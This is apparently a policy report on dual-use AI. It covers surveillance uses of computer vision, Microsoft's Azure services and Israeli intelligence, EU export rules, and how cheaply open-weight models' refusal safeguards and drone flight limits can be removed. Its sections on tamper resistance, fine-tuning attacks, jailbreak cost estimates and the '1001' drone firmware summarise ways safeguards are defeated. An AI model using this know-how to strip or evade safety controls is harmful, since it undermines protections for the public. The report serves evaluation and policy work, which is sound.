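A large study of patents suggests that research on interpreting images often feeds into surveillance systems. *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 19,000 papers from a computer-vision conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. The number of papers contributing to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. The United States and China produced far more of these papers than any other country.

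The researchers also annotated a random sample of 100 papers and 100 citing patents by hand, according to 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, a report on an earlier version of the study. In the published results, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data relating to humans. The margin of error for samples of this size is about six or seven percentage points either way, so the finding that most of this work concerns people is secure.

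It is less clear how much of the work is harmful. Software that stops a driverless car from hitting a pedestrian also extracts data about a human, as does the Zagreb search drone. A patent may never become a product. The fivefold rise is in the number of papers, which would go up even if the conference had only grown. The study is good evidence that benign and surveillance uses rely on the same sensing and decision layers, but it doesn't measure how much work it takes to turn a paper into a working system.

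The study found that papers often call people "objects", so an expert reviewer who relied on a paper's own description could miss a surveillance use that needs no further research.

### Cloud services and the war in Gaza

The best-documented recent case involves products far more general than face recognition. Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) reviewed internal company data for *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, an Associated Press investigation. They found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology rose in March 2024 to nearly 200 times its level before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. By July 2024 the military was storing more than 13.6 petabytes on Microsoft's servers, twice as much as before the attack.

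An Israeli intelligence officer told reporters that the military used Microsoft's Azure cloud platform to compile, transcribe and translate calls and messages gathered through mass surveillance. Staff could then cross-check the results with the military's own targeting systems. A transcription tool works the same way on an intercepted call as on a business meeting, so this use wouldn't require changing the tool.

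The Israeli military replied that its analysts use AI to help identify targets, then examine each target independently with senior officers. It said the tools had often helped reduce civilian casualties. OpenAI, whose models the military bought through Microsoft's Azure, said it had no partnership with the military. Microsoft did not comment.

In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and Local Call, alleged that Israel's signals-intelligence agency, Unit 8200, had begun storing the calls of millions of Palestinians on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The unit's own servers could hold only the calls of tens of thousands whom it classed as suspects. Leaked documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million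 hours of audio, though it was unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200.

Three months earlier, Microsoft (2025) had said that internal and external reviews had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI to harm people in Gaza. After the August report, the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September, its president told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the inquiry had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting and that Microsoft had disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI services. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, released around June 2026, left those findings unchanged.

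| Point | Status | Evidence and replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft sold cloud and AI services, including translation, to Israel's defence ministry | Established | Microsoft confirms it |
| The ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands | Established | Microsoft's business records; the army had denied that Microsoft worked with it on storing data |
| The storage held calls from mass surveillance of civilians | Alleged, with partial support | Leaked documents and 11 sources; Microsoft said it had been unaware of any such surveillance, and never examined the content |
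| Officers used the calls to plan airstrikes | Alleged | Three intelligence sources; the army says it follows international law |
| Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon | Alleged | The Guardian's sources; neither Amazon nor the army responded to the newspaper |

Microsoft's finding of "no evidence" in May was weak from the start because the company couldn't see what customers did on their own servers or on other firms' clouds. Its reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read company documents, but Microsoft chose not to look at the ministry's content on Azure because it promises customers privacy. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access. A supplier that can't inspect the data may therefore learn about a harmful use from a newspaper, years after it began.

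Local staff may know more than headquarters. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that Microsoft investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough about the ministry's use of its systems. The subsidiary's head and several other managers have left. Microsoft's summary does not mention this.

Microsoft's remedies mostly concern customers and employees. The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance* (2026) lists stricter reviews before national-security contracts, closer oversight of security clearances in some countries, and periodic policy reviews. Employees can also report concerns anonymously. These remedies apply the second view, which makes sense here because a technical examination of Azure would have found ordinary storage and translation.

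The case is an imperfect example of harm without modification because, according to +972 Magazine, engineers from Microsoft and Unit 8200 built a customised, segregated area within Azure. Microsoft replied that the unit was testing security protections that the company also offers to banks and retailers. Even by the magazine's account, much of this work went into making the platform acceptable to an intelligence agency, and the ability to store and search recordings was already on sale.

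It is also unclear how much the military lost when Microsoft withdrew the services. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) cites Israeli reports in which unnamed military officials claimed that the unit had backed up its data and suffered no operational damage. The officials had an obvious reason to play down the loss. But one of +972 Magazine's sources also thought that buying servers would have been much cheaper than using Azure, while others said military servers alone could not cope. GeekWire relays the Guardian's account of a planned move to Amazon, and the campaign group EFF complains that Amazon did not acknowledge its request for information. If the officials are right, any single supplier added little danger, even though cloud storage in general may have made the project possible.

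### Article 5 and its definition of surveillance

Article 5 of the EU's dual-use regulation covers unlisted surveillance technology that may be used for repression, but only if it is a "cyber-surveillance item". This means a dual-use item "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" through data from information and telecommunication systems.

The Council of the EU's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items* (2024) define an item as "specially designed" if covert surveillance was the main purpose of its development, even if it has other uses. This definition is looser than the MTCR's, but it still excludes the station cameras, because their developers wanted to find lost children. The definition doesn't cover the products most likely to do harm without modification, which are those developed for a benign purpose that can serve a harmful one with the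 same function.

The word "covert" causes a different problem, because surveillance is covert when people can't objectively expect it, and most people expect a camera they can see. The guidelines partly address this by treating data collection in public as potentially covert if somebody diverts the data to purposes people don't know about. This is close to the case where a system's output goes to a new recipient. But the diversion may happen years after the sale, and an exporter has to notify the authorities only if it has "positive knowledge" of the intended misuse. The exporter must take steps to find out, but a theoretical risk doesn't count as knowledge.

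Under the guidelines, video cameras that watch a population are not cyber-surveillance items by themselves, because they need other technology to analyse what they record, but the whole system, including the AI, could be one. SIPRI finds it hard to see how face recognition using visible street cameras would meet the definition, although the guidelines suggest that it could. Companies had asked for concrete examples and case studies, but the published version has none.

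SIPRI adds that Germany and Spain have put data-retention systems, which store surveillance data for police and intelligence agencies, on their national control lists. A purpose-built archive for intercepted calls may therefore need a licence that ordinary storage doesn't, even if both hold the same recordings.

In 2024, EU member states received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items to 71 destinations, according to the European Commission. They issued 293 authorisations and 13 denials, compared with 330 and 20 in 2023. The 2024 figures amount to one denial for about every 23 authorisations, compared with one for every 38 for individual dual-use licences in general. The higher denial rate may mean that authorities are stricter about surveillance items or that the applications are riskier.

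| Item, 2024 | Applications |
| --- | --- |
| Telecommunications interception systems | 233 |
| Communication monitoring software | 46 |
| Intrusion software | 18 |
| Everything else | 23 |
| Total | 320 |

The three named types are already on the EU's control list, and makers design them for interception or intrusion. The last row, calculated by subtraction, covers the other listed types and any unlisted items under Article 5. An exporter that decides its product was not "specially designed" for covert surveillance, and hears nothing from the authorities, has no reason to apply for a licence. The figures therefore help track the trade in interception equipment, but they can't show how many ordinary camera or data systems went to buyers who used them for repression.

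### Recording the harms that need no modification

The evaluator should list the harms that the system can do as supplied, naming the actor and what that actor still lacks, before estimating the cost of conversions. An evaluator who starts with conversions may spend weeks on the wrong question. A report that it would cost $40,000 to turn the station cameras into a tracking network for an outside gang is no help if the operator can misuse them today at no cost. For the imaginary station, the list might begin like this.

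| Harm | Technical change | What the actor still needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Police follow protest organisers | None | Photographs and an order |
| An employee tracks a former partner | None | One photograph and no one checking the search records |
| A security service receives every match | None, if the system can already export them | An agreement with the operator |
| Gates refuse entry to people on a list | New software and a link to the gates | Engineers, money and time, which the evaluator should estimate |

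Only the last row needs an engineering estimate. The others need evidence about who holds logins, what photographs exist, who can approve a search and whether anyone audits it. The evaluator has to ask the operator and read the local law, because these things can't be measured in a laboratory. The answers apply only to one installation at one date, and an identical system in another country may need a new assessment.

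A surveillance system can do harm by working badly, whereas a drone that misses its target nine times in ten is a poor weapon. A system that matches the wrong face can lead police to arrest an innocent person, and an authority that wants to frighten people may not mind such errors. Mednick and colleagues quote an Israeli intelligence officer who had seen targeting mistakes based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic. A harm threshold that requires accurate identification would leave out these cases, so the evaluator should count harm from false matches separately.

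### When a camera network deserves suspicion

Rating surveillance systems by how little modification they need to cause harm could make every camera network look suspect. A shopkeeper can use a single camera to spy on a neighbour without modifying it. If an evaluator flags that shop and a national face-recognition network the same way, officials will soon ignore the flag. Evaluators can distinguish the two by the system's scale, whether it identifies people, and whether it is linked to the use of force.

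Scale is how many people the system covers and how long it keeps their data. The reported change at Unit 8200 was mainly in scale, from tens of thousands of people to millions. Officers using the older archive had to decide first whom they suspected, while the larger one would let them search the past calls of someone who had never interested them before. An intelligence officer told +972 Magazine that when there wasn't a good enough reason for an arrest, they found the excuse in the archive. That is one anonymous account, but it describes a use that a small archive of suspects couldn't support.

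A camera network's ability to identify people determines how much human work it takes to track someone. A town with 500 cameras would record 12,000 hours of video a day. If one person can watch four screens for eight hours, the town would need 375 people to see everything once, and they still might not recognise the person they want. With reliable face matching, one person could search for a name. A network with face matching could therefore be used to follow a chosen resident as supplied, while one without it would need either a large staff or new software.

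A surveillance system is linked to force when someone who can detain or attack people acts on its output. The important details are how quickly they act and who checks the match. The Decoder summarises April 2024 reporting by +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, an Israeli military system that rates how likely people are to be militants. According to intelligence officers, it flagged up to 37,000 Palestinians, and staff often spent about 20 seconds on each target. If both figures are right and every name was checked for that long, the whole list would have taken about 206 hours, or five weeks' work for one person. The military disputes that Lavender was an automated kill list and says such systems assist analysts without replacing their decisions.

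A shop camera that overwrites its footage after three days, does not identify people and has no connection to the police would score low on all three criteria. Station cameras that match faces but send alerts only to a lost-property office would score in the middle, and would need reassessment if the police asked for a feed. Someone still has to set the cutoffs, and a small system can be very dangerous to one person, as when an employee uses a few cameras to track a former partner. The evaluator should therefore keep minor systems in the record and use the three criteria to decide which systems to examine first.

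General-purpose services are harder to rank. Azure offers every customer enormous scale, but a storage account has no list of suspects and no link to an army until a customer supplies them. Berger asks whether a company that objects to surveillance on its cloud should also worry about governments using Word or Excel. All of these products would look alike if they were judged before sale. An evaluator can tell them apart only by assessing what the customer has built, and must repeat the assessment when the customer adds a new source of data or starts sending the results to someone else.

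## Whether built-in safeguards keep conversion costly

Camera networks can often do harm as supplied, but many other systems have to be modified first. Their makers say built-in safeguards keep those modifications difficult. A language model may refuse to help with an attack, and a drone's software may block takeoff beside an airport. An evaluator can check such a claim by estimating the repurposing cost with and without the safeguard. The difference is what the safeguard adds for a given actor at a given date.

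### Measuring tamper resistance

A model's tamper resistance is how much modification its safeguards can withstand. Measuring it requires tracking the model's general ability as well as its harmfulness, because crude modification can produce a model that never refuses but has lost its useful knowledge. When Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set no limit on lost ability in *TamperBench*, one model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%.

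Their benchmark therefore counts a modification only if the model keeps at least 90% of its original ability score. An automated judge rates the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether they comply and how specific and convincing they are. If H(t) is the average rating after a modification t, U(t) is the ability score after it and U₀ is the ability score before it, then the worst-case harmfulness is

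H* = the maximum of H(t) over all tested t with U(t) ≥ 0.9 × U₀.

A model that originally scored 45% on the ability test would have to keep at least 40.5%.

In one study, researchers applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, trying 40 settings for each kind. Every model's worst-case harmfulness score was above 0.74, and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without extra defences scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Five of the 21 models had extra defences, one of which lowered the worst-case score by 0.12. But even before tampering, the model with that defence scored only about 18% on the ability test, compared with about 45% for the same model without it. Even training on harmless data weakened safeguards, so a hospital that adapts a model to its own notes may unintentionally remove some of the protection.

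These scores show that attackers can remove the safeguards, but not how much it costs to do so. They were all measured at a single budget, which nobody has priced. A high score also doesn't always result from tampering, since one model scored 0.64 as released. The benchmark results cover only safeguards that work by refusal, and mostly small models, though a 70-billion-parameter model resisted no better in a preliminary test, where it scored 0.93.

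*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the refusal training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. A tester reportedly spent a similar amount, $500, on Kimi K2.5 in 2026.

### Why the protection wears off

A developer must choose a defence before release, but an attacker can study the released weights and then decide how long to train. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed fifteen defences in *A Few Steps Further* and found that all of them are designed for an attacker who makes only limited changes to the model. Some keep the model safe against small changes to its weights. Some scramble what the model has stored about harmful requests. Others simulate a short attack during training, or link harmful skill to general ability so that the model loses one as it gains the other. Nothing enforces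 these protections after release, and they no longer apply once enough further training has changed the model more than its developers prepared for.

To test this, the team put six of the defences on four models and trained each combination on the same harmful examples at three speeds. That gave 72 runs of 3,375 steps each, where a step is one adjustment of the model's weights after a small batch of examples. All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372 on a similar scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 at the fastest speed, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model.

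Although all 72 cases showed a rise, the rises varied in size, and the smallest was only 0.022. One defence kept one model below 0.07 throughout, but that model started with an ability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the same model without the defence. In some other runs the model became more harmful but less capable, which an attacker may not want. Each combination was also run only once. Still, the study is good evidence against trusting a test that stops early, because most attackers who can run 100 steps can also run 1,000.

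Developers tend to report better results for their own defences than outside testers find. Casper and colleagues observe that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, while outside testers find that the best methods resist several hundred steps. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Counting steps is a reasonable way to compare two defences, but estimating the budget an actor would need requires converting those steps into money and time.

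### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge that it still has. Filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject before training, so the model never learns it. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on biology relevant to weapons. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile training on 300 million tokens (words or fragments of words), more than ten times as much as models whose defences were added after the main training.

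The filtered models could still use dangerous information if an attacker supplied it, for example through a search tool, and none of the defences stopped an attacker who combined methods. The tests used exam-style questions, which measure knowledge rather than the ability to cause harm. Filtering also seems to work better for removing precise knowledge than general tendencies. Other researchers found that filtering out toxic text did not reliably make their models safer.

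O'Brien and colleagues ask whether 10,000 training steps is enough and concede that it is "not a very large amount". Anyone equipped to train for 100 steps can train for longer at little extra cost. Maiwald and colleagues put the cost of the whole 10,000-step attack at about $50 of computing. That buys roughly ten hours on a single chip, so finishing in the "minutes" that Casper and colleagues mention would require many chips or a shorter attack.

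Data may be the larger expense. O'Brien and colleagues took their material from a public biology, chemistry and cybersecurity collection that cost more than $200,000 to create, and a truly dangerous collection might need experts who are hard to hire. However, only the first team has to pay for a suitable collection if later attackers can download it, and most of the relevant protein sequences are already public.

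Wallace and colleagues found no such benefit in gpt-oss. OpenAI had cut several biology data sets by about half, yet the model did as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that cut. The two findings may not conflict. A model may still learn most of a subject from half the material, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed every document that contained two or more terms from a long list. Casper and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on how developers filter the data, and complain that developers rarely publish enough detail to allow comparison.

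In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues raised a more serious challenge. They proved in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that removing harmful information from a model does not by itself guarantee that the model will be slow to relearn it. They then prepared the Deep Ignorance models with a step that takes little compute and leaves a model's answers unchanged, and retrained them.

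| Accuracy after 293 steps | Questions used in training | New questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered model | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered model | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered model, after the preparation | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that the original resistance was an artefact of how the model's weights were expressed. This goes further than their evidence, because the preparation closed the gap on the training questions but only about three-fifths of it on new ones, and the comparison used three short runs of each model. The experiment does show that, as with Evo 2, testing only the standard attack would overestimate how hard the model is to convert.

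### Twenty times a very small cost

Developers can also make a model worse at a subject during training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) did this with small models, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered out medical documents, then periodically interrupted training to make the model worse at predicting medical text. Afterwards they counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered model of the same size.

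| Model size (parameters) | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The ratio grows with model size, which is encouraging, and the models lost little general ability. But the cost is still very small even when multiplied by twenty. At the computing speed and price that Maiwald and colleagues assume, retraining the largest of these models on 2.09 million tokens would take one chip about 40 seconds and cost about four cents. A model 100 times as large that needed the same number of tokens would cost about $4. The number of tokens would have to keep rising steeply with model size for the computing cost to deter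 anyone.

### Flight limits and the "1001" firmware

Drone makers also build limits into software. A drone with geofencing compares its position with a map and will not take off or fly inside certain zones, such as the area around a runway. In January 2025 DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, dropped its no-fly zones in the United States. Pilots who wanted to enter one of those zones previously had to find a workaround. Now the app shows a warning based on official aviation data, which they can dismiss with a tap. DJI argued that responsibility for a flight lies with the operator, and no American rule obliged it to keep the restriction. A drone maker can thus strengthen or remove a safeguard after the sale, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do to copies that people have already downloaded.

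In July 2023 a Russian volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front released "1001", modified control software (firmware) for the DJI Mavic 3. It removes DJI's flight limits, makes the drone more resistant to false GPS signals and allows larger batteries, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. It also turns off the identification signal that drone detectors pick up, according to Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*. DJI opposes military use and stopped selling to both Russia and Ukraine, but both armies get its drones through third parties.

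The group does not publish its firmware. An owner takes the drone to a service centre, where staff install the firmware from a laptop the group supplies. By August 2024 the group claimed to have more than 400 such centres.

| When | Drones the group or its centres claim to have altered |
| --- | --- |
| By August 2024 | More than 90,000 |
| 16 August 2024 | 100,000 |
| 2 March 2025 | 200,000 |
| Late May 2025 | 250,000 |

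Nobody outside the network can verify these figures, and DroneXL reports that Samuel Bendett, an analyst of Russian military technology, doubts them. Shakirov considers them plausible, because 100,000 drones between August and March is about 500 a day, or one or two per centre. That shows only that the centres could have done the work. The group has an obvious motive to exaggerate, and if it counts a drone again whenever staff install a new version, the number of separate drones is lower. But even a tenth of the latest total would be 25,000 drones, which would still mean that DJI's limits had failed on a large scale.

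The drones' built-in limits failed to keep conversion difficult because the developers had to defeat them only once for each drone model and software version. Soldiers needed a drone and a service centre, but no programming skill.

In July 2025 unknown attackers broke into the servers that distribute the firmware, displayed false messages on the laptops and shut the servers down. The group said the firmware was intact but told the centres to disconnect their laptops. Shakirov estimates that the pause could delay 500 to 560 conversions a day, or at least 5,000 drones over ten days, if the group's figures are right. He adds that other altered firmware exists, so some owners could have used that instead.

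The group had controlled distribution to keep the firmware from civilians and Ukrainian forces, but this also gave the attackers a single target. If the group had posted the file publicly, as people do with AI models whose refusals have been removed, shutting down its servers would have achieved much less.

### What the robot makers promised

Several makers of ground robots rely on a promise they made in an open letter in October 2022. Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They also said they would review customers' intended uses where possible and explore technical features that could reduce the risk.

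The letter set up no auditor or penalty. A signatory can write the promise into its terms of sale and refuse to repair or update a robot whose owner violates those terms. That may deter a company that depends on spare parts, but someone who buys a robot second-hand and needs to use it only once has little to lose. A buyer can also go to a maker that did not sign, such as Ghost Robotics, whose four-legged robot appeared with a rifle on its back at a military trade show in Washington in 2021.

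The pledge is a check on buyers, so it may affect who gets a robot from the factory but not how much work it takes to convert one. The promised technical features could change that. An evaluator should give credit for them only after a maker has built them and someone has tried to defeat them.

### How long a measured cost stays valid

The effort needed to defeat a safeguard can drop suddenly if someone publishes a method. It can also fall steadily as tools improve, and coding agents have made it fall faster. In March 2026, an engineer used an agent to repeat most of the Evo 2 study in a weekend. That left a 2025 estimate of several weeks of expert time badly out of date, although newly published code explained part of the speed-up.

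Agents speed up only part of a conversion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that converting a drone takes 200 hours of programming, 60 hours of flight tests and 40 hours of mechanical work. An agent that makes the programming ten times faster cuts the total from 300 hours to 120. If programming took no time at all, 100 hours would remain. In general, if a share p of the work is programming and an agent makes it k times faster, the share of the original time that remains is

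1 − p + p/k.

For a language model, p may be close to 1, so the labour could fall almost as fast as agents improve. For a drone, the labour levels off at the time needed for testing and assembly, until other tools speed those up.

A similar calculation gives a rough lifetime for a safeguard. If the safeguard multiplies the cost of conversion by m, and improving tools then halve that cost every T months, the cost returns to its original unprotected level after T × log₂ m months. A twentyfold increase takes about 4.3 halvings to undo, or 26 months if each takes six months and 13 if each takes three. Nobody has a good estimate of T for harmful conversions. Evaluators could get one by repeating the same attempt every few months with the newest agents. Until they do, cost measurements more than a few months old deserve little trust for work that is mostly software.

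An agent's own safeguards can stop an attacker who relies on it. The agent in the Evo 2 experiment never refused, but others might. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures the strength of such safeguards by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that defeats a model's refusals across many requests. It found that some developers' defences were hardened while others were quick and cheap to defeat, so an attacker who fails with one model can try another.

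When the testers find no jailbreak, they report a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding one instead of declaring the model safe. In a simplified example with invented numbers, if 300 random attempts at $2 each all fail, the chance of success per attempt is probably below 1%, so an attacker searching the same way should expect to spend at least $200. This bound is more informative than reporting only that the attempts failed, although a cleverer search could cost less.

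### The case for safeguards

Most people who might misuse a system will never modify it. An unskilled user of gpt-oss gets a version that refuses questions about biological threats, unless they look for an altered one. A drone that won't take off near a runway stops careless pilots and probably some malicious ones. Safeguards can also help against limited tampering. When Hossain and colleagues restricted the attacker to 64 steps and mostly harmless data, one carefully tuned defence cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. It did almost nothing against a full-strength attack.

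Safeguards also delay conversion, which gives software makers time to repair flaws and governments time to prepare. The length of the delay depends on how many people are trying and whether they share what they find. Suppose 20 teams work separately, each has the same small chance of success every day, and each would need 200 days on average. The first success would come after about ten days on average. If that team posts its altered model, the delay ends for everyone else too. A physical safeguard that adds two days of work to converting a drone holds up better, because the two days are needed for every drone.

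Tse and colleagues argue that because developers of open-weight models can't monitor use or withdraw a release, they should set lower warning levels for dangerous capabilities than developers of closed models do. The measured costs of removing safeguards support this. A safeguard that an attacker can remove for $50 may be adequate for a model whose misuse would be a nuisance, but it is a poor reason to release a model that could help someone start an epidemic.

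## Whether results from language models carry over to robots: one search drone assessed

Most measurements of what it costs to turn a benign system to harm come from language models. A regulator judging a rescue drone needs to know how much of this evidence applies to the drone. The low cost of retraining probably carries over, but the evidence about refusals mostly doesn't, and a robot needs working hardware as well as software.

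### What changes when a model controls a machine

The newest general-purpose robot models are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) says that the models it tests "cannot refuse: they output only actions". An attacker has no refusal training to remove, and so doesn't need to spend the few hundred dollars it took to strip the refusals from a chatbot. A separate filter can screen the instructions, but the filters in that study reacted more to how an instruction was worded than to whether it was harmful, and the owner of a robot with open software can leave the filter out.

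Safeguards inside perception models look about as weak as those inside language models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* that built-in resistance to retraining in image generators and image classifiers often failed when an attacker used an approach the defenders had not prepared for.

A robot has less room for error than a chatbot, because a user can ask again after a useless answer, while a drone may lose its target or hit a tree after one bad turn. Suppose a drone has to keep a person in view for ten minutes, and losing sight once ends the attempt. If it gets through each ten-second stretch 99% of the time, and the stretches are independent, it will last the full ten minutes only 55% of the time (0.99⁶⁰). To succeed in eight trials out of ten, it would need to get through each stretch 99.6% of the time. A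 drone can therefore look nearly perfect in a short demonstration and still fall well short of eight successes in ten full trials.

Flight also limits which models a drone can use. Gorpynich (2026) writes in *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions* that most decisions have to come within milliseconds and that a drone can carry only a small, light computer that uses little power. Specialist software can handle fast flight. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* that an autonomous drone won a major race against three former human world champions. A builder may therefore need a specialist flight controller as well as a general model, and the cost depends on whether somebody already offers such a controller.

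Hardware is usually harder to copy than software because somebody has to build every unit. But CSIS reports that in Ukraine an adversary can copy a hardware design within weeks, though it takes much longer if the maker has encrypted the software. A drone with open software lacks that protection.

### What it takes to adapt a robot model

Developers train a general-purpose robot model on a large collection of recorded movements. A user then fine-tunes it on demonstrations, which are recordings of a new task done correctly. Physical Intelligence, which developed the open-weight model π0, expects most users to fine-tune it on data from their own robots.

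Several teams have adapted such models to machines very different from the arms they were trained on. *AIR-VLA* (2026) and *Exp2VLA* (2026) used simulated drones, while *π, But Make It Fly* (Tucker, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a real one. *Bridging Embodiment Gaps* (2025) used a soft robot arm, and *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) provides a low-cost real-world benchmark that other laboratories can reproduce. The robotics company Generalist reports using the least data, in *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* and an earlier announcement of its GEN-1 model. All the tasks were ordinary, such as folding boxes or flying through a gate.

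| Robot or task | What the adaptation took | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Various tasks with π0 | 1 to 20 hours of data | Physical Intelligence |
| Real drone with a gripper | 270 demonstrations by human pilots, plus 50 synthetic ones | Tucker and colleagues |
| Simulated drone with an arm | 30 to 50 demonstrations per task | *AIR-VLA* |
| Simulated drone navigation | 1,500 flights of about 5 seconds, one consumer graphics card | *Exp2VLA* |
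| Low-cost benchmark | 500 demonstrations, 40,000 training steps | *VLA-REPLICA* |
| Soft robot arm | About 56 hours on one A100 chip | *Bridging Embodiment Gaps* |
| Simple repetitive tasks, GEN-1 | About 1 hour of robot data per task | Generalist |
| Short, simple tasks, GEN-1.5 | 5 minutes of data (about 50 demonstrations) per task | Generalist |

The computing is cheap. *Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation with Real-Life Human Activity Videos* (2025) reports eight hours of fine-tuning on eight H100 chips, which would cost about $256 at $4 per chip-hour. The soft arm's 56 hours on an A100 would cost $224 at the same rate, but A100s are older and usually rent for less.

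*SOPHON* (2024) provides a standard for judging such figures. It proposes that adapting a protected model to a restricted task should take at least about as many resources as training a new model for that task, which is close to the goal that Henderson and colleagues set. The team that spent eight hours on fine-tuning had spent two days on the main training, six times as long on the same chips. The full saving is larger, because the main training started from an existing model and a large collection of videos that somebody else had paid for.

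Generalist's results show how much the earlier training contributes. On a selection of simple tasks, GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 64% for the company's previous model and 19% for a model trained only on the task itself. GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, and 83% after the five minutes of data in the table. Generalist concludes that the effort of adapting a model "becomes negligible" past a certain amount of pretraining. However, the company was testing its own product on short tasks that it chose, and it says that GEN-1 fell short of 99% on some other tasks. Generalist can check who uses GEN-1 because it offers the model through an early-access programme, whereas anyone can download π0.

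The drone experiment is a better guide to search drones. Tucker and colleagues fine-tuned π0, a model trained on robot arms, to make a drone pick up a stuffed penguin and put it in a bin. After fine-tuning alone, the drone picked up the penguin in 10 of 20 flights and never got it into the bin. With two changes to the control software, it managed 20 pickups and 10 placements. The better of two models without π0's earlier training managed two pickups and no placements. The team found that π0's visual skills carried over to the drone but its control of movement did not. An estimate of the effort that covered only fine-tuning would have left out the software changes that took the drone from never finishing the task to finishing it half the time.

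The adapted drone also depended on its surroundings. It flew through a gate and hovered over the penguin in 19 of 20 flights when the gate was where it had been in training. When the team moved the gate, the drone got through in 2 of 15 flights. A motion-capture system in the room supplied the drone's position throughout, and a rescue drone on a mountain has no such system. These limits don't make adaptation expensive, but they suggest that a low cost for a laboratory task is little evidence of how the drone would perform outdoors against a person trying to get away.

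### No published price for a repurposed drone

Nobody appears to have published a full measurement of what it takes to repurpose a robot's perception or navigation system, one that specifies the actor, the harm threshold and the cost. The closest attempts are incomplete. OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person* summarises an evaluation in which publicly available AI models wrote software that let a cheap drone follow someone around a house using face recognition. The summary gives no working hours or success rate. Live Science's *AI drone that could hunt and kill people built in just hours* reports an engineer's claim that he and a colleague got a small drone to find and chase people within a few hours, but the source is a social-media post about a game, with no defined test.

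Timing people on a harmless robot task is the easiest part of the method to borrow, and Anthropic has done it. In August 2025, it randomly divided eight researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked them to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use the company's Claude model (Anthropic, *Project Fetch*, 2025). Ilie, Freeman and Troy (*Project Fetch*, 2026) later gave a newer Claude model the same programming tasks with almost no human help.

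| Who did the work | Time for the four tasks that both teams finished |
| --- | --- |
| Team without Claude, August 2025 | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude, August 2025 | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, reported June 2026 | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

There was only one human team in each condition, so the twofold gap between them could partly reflect who was on which team. The drop in the time needed for the software to under ten minutes is too large to explain that way. Within a year, an estimate based on the unaided team's time would have been about 38 times too high. But precise movement remained difficult. Neither the teams nor the newer model got the dog to bring the ball back by itself, although a researcher with more robotics experience did.

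### A rescue drone with open software

The rescue drone assessed here is invented, as are all the figures about it. It sells for $6,000, flies for 40 minutes, detects people and follows whichever person the operator picks. The company that sells it publishes the software for anyone to use or change.

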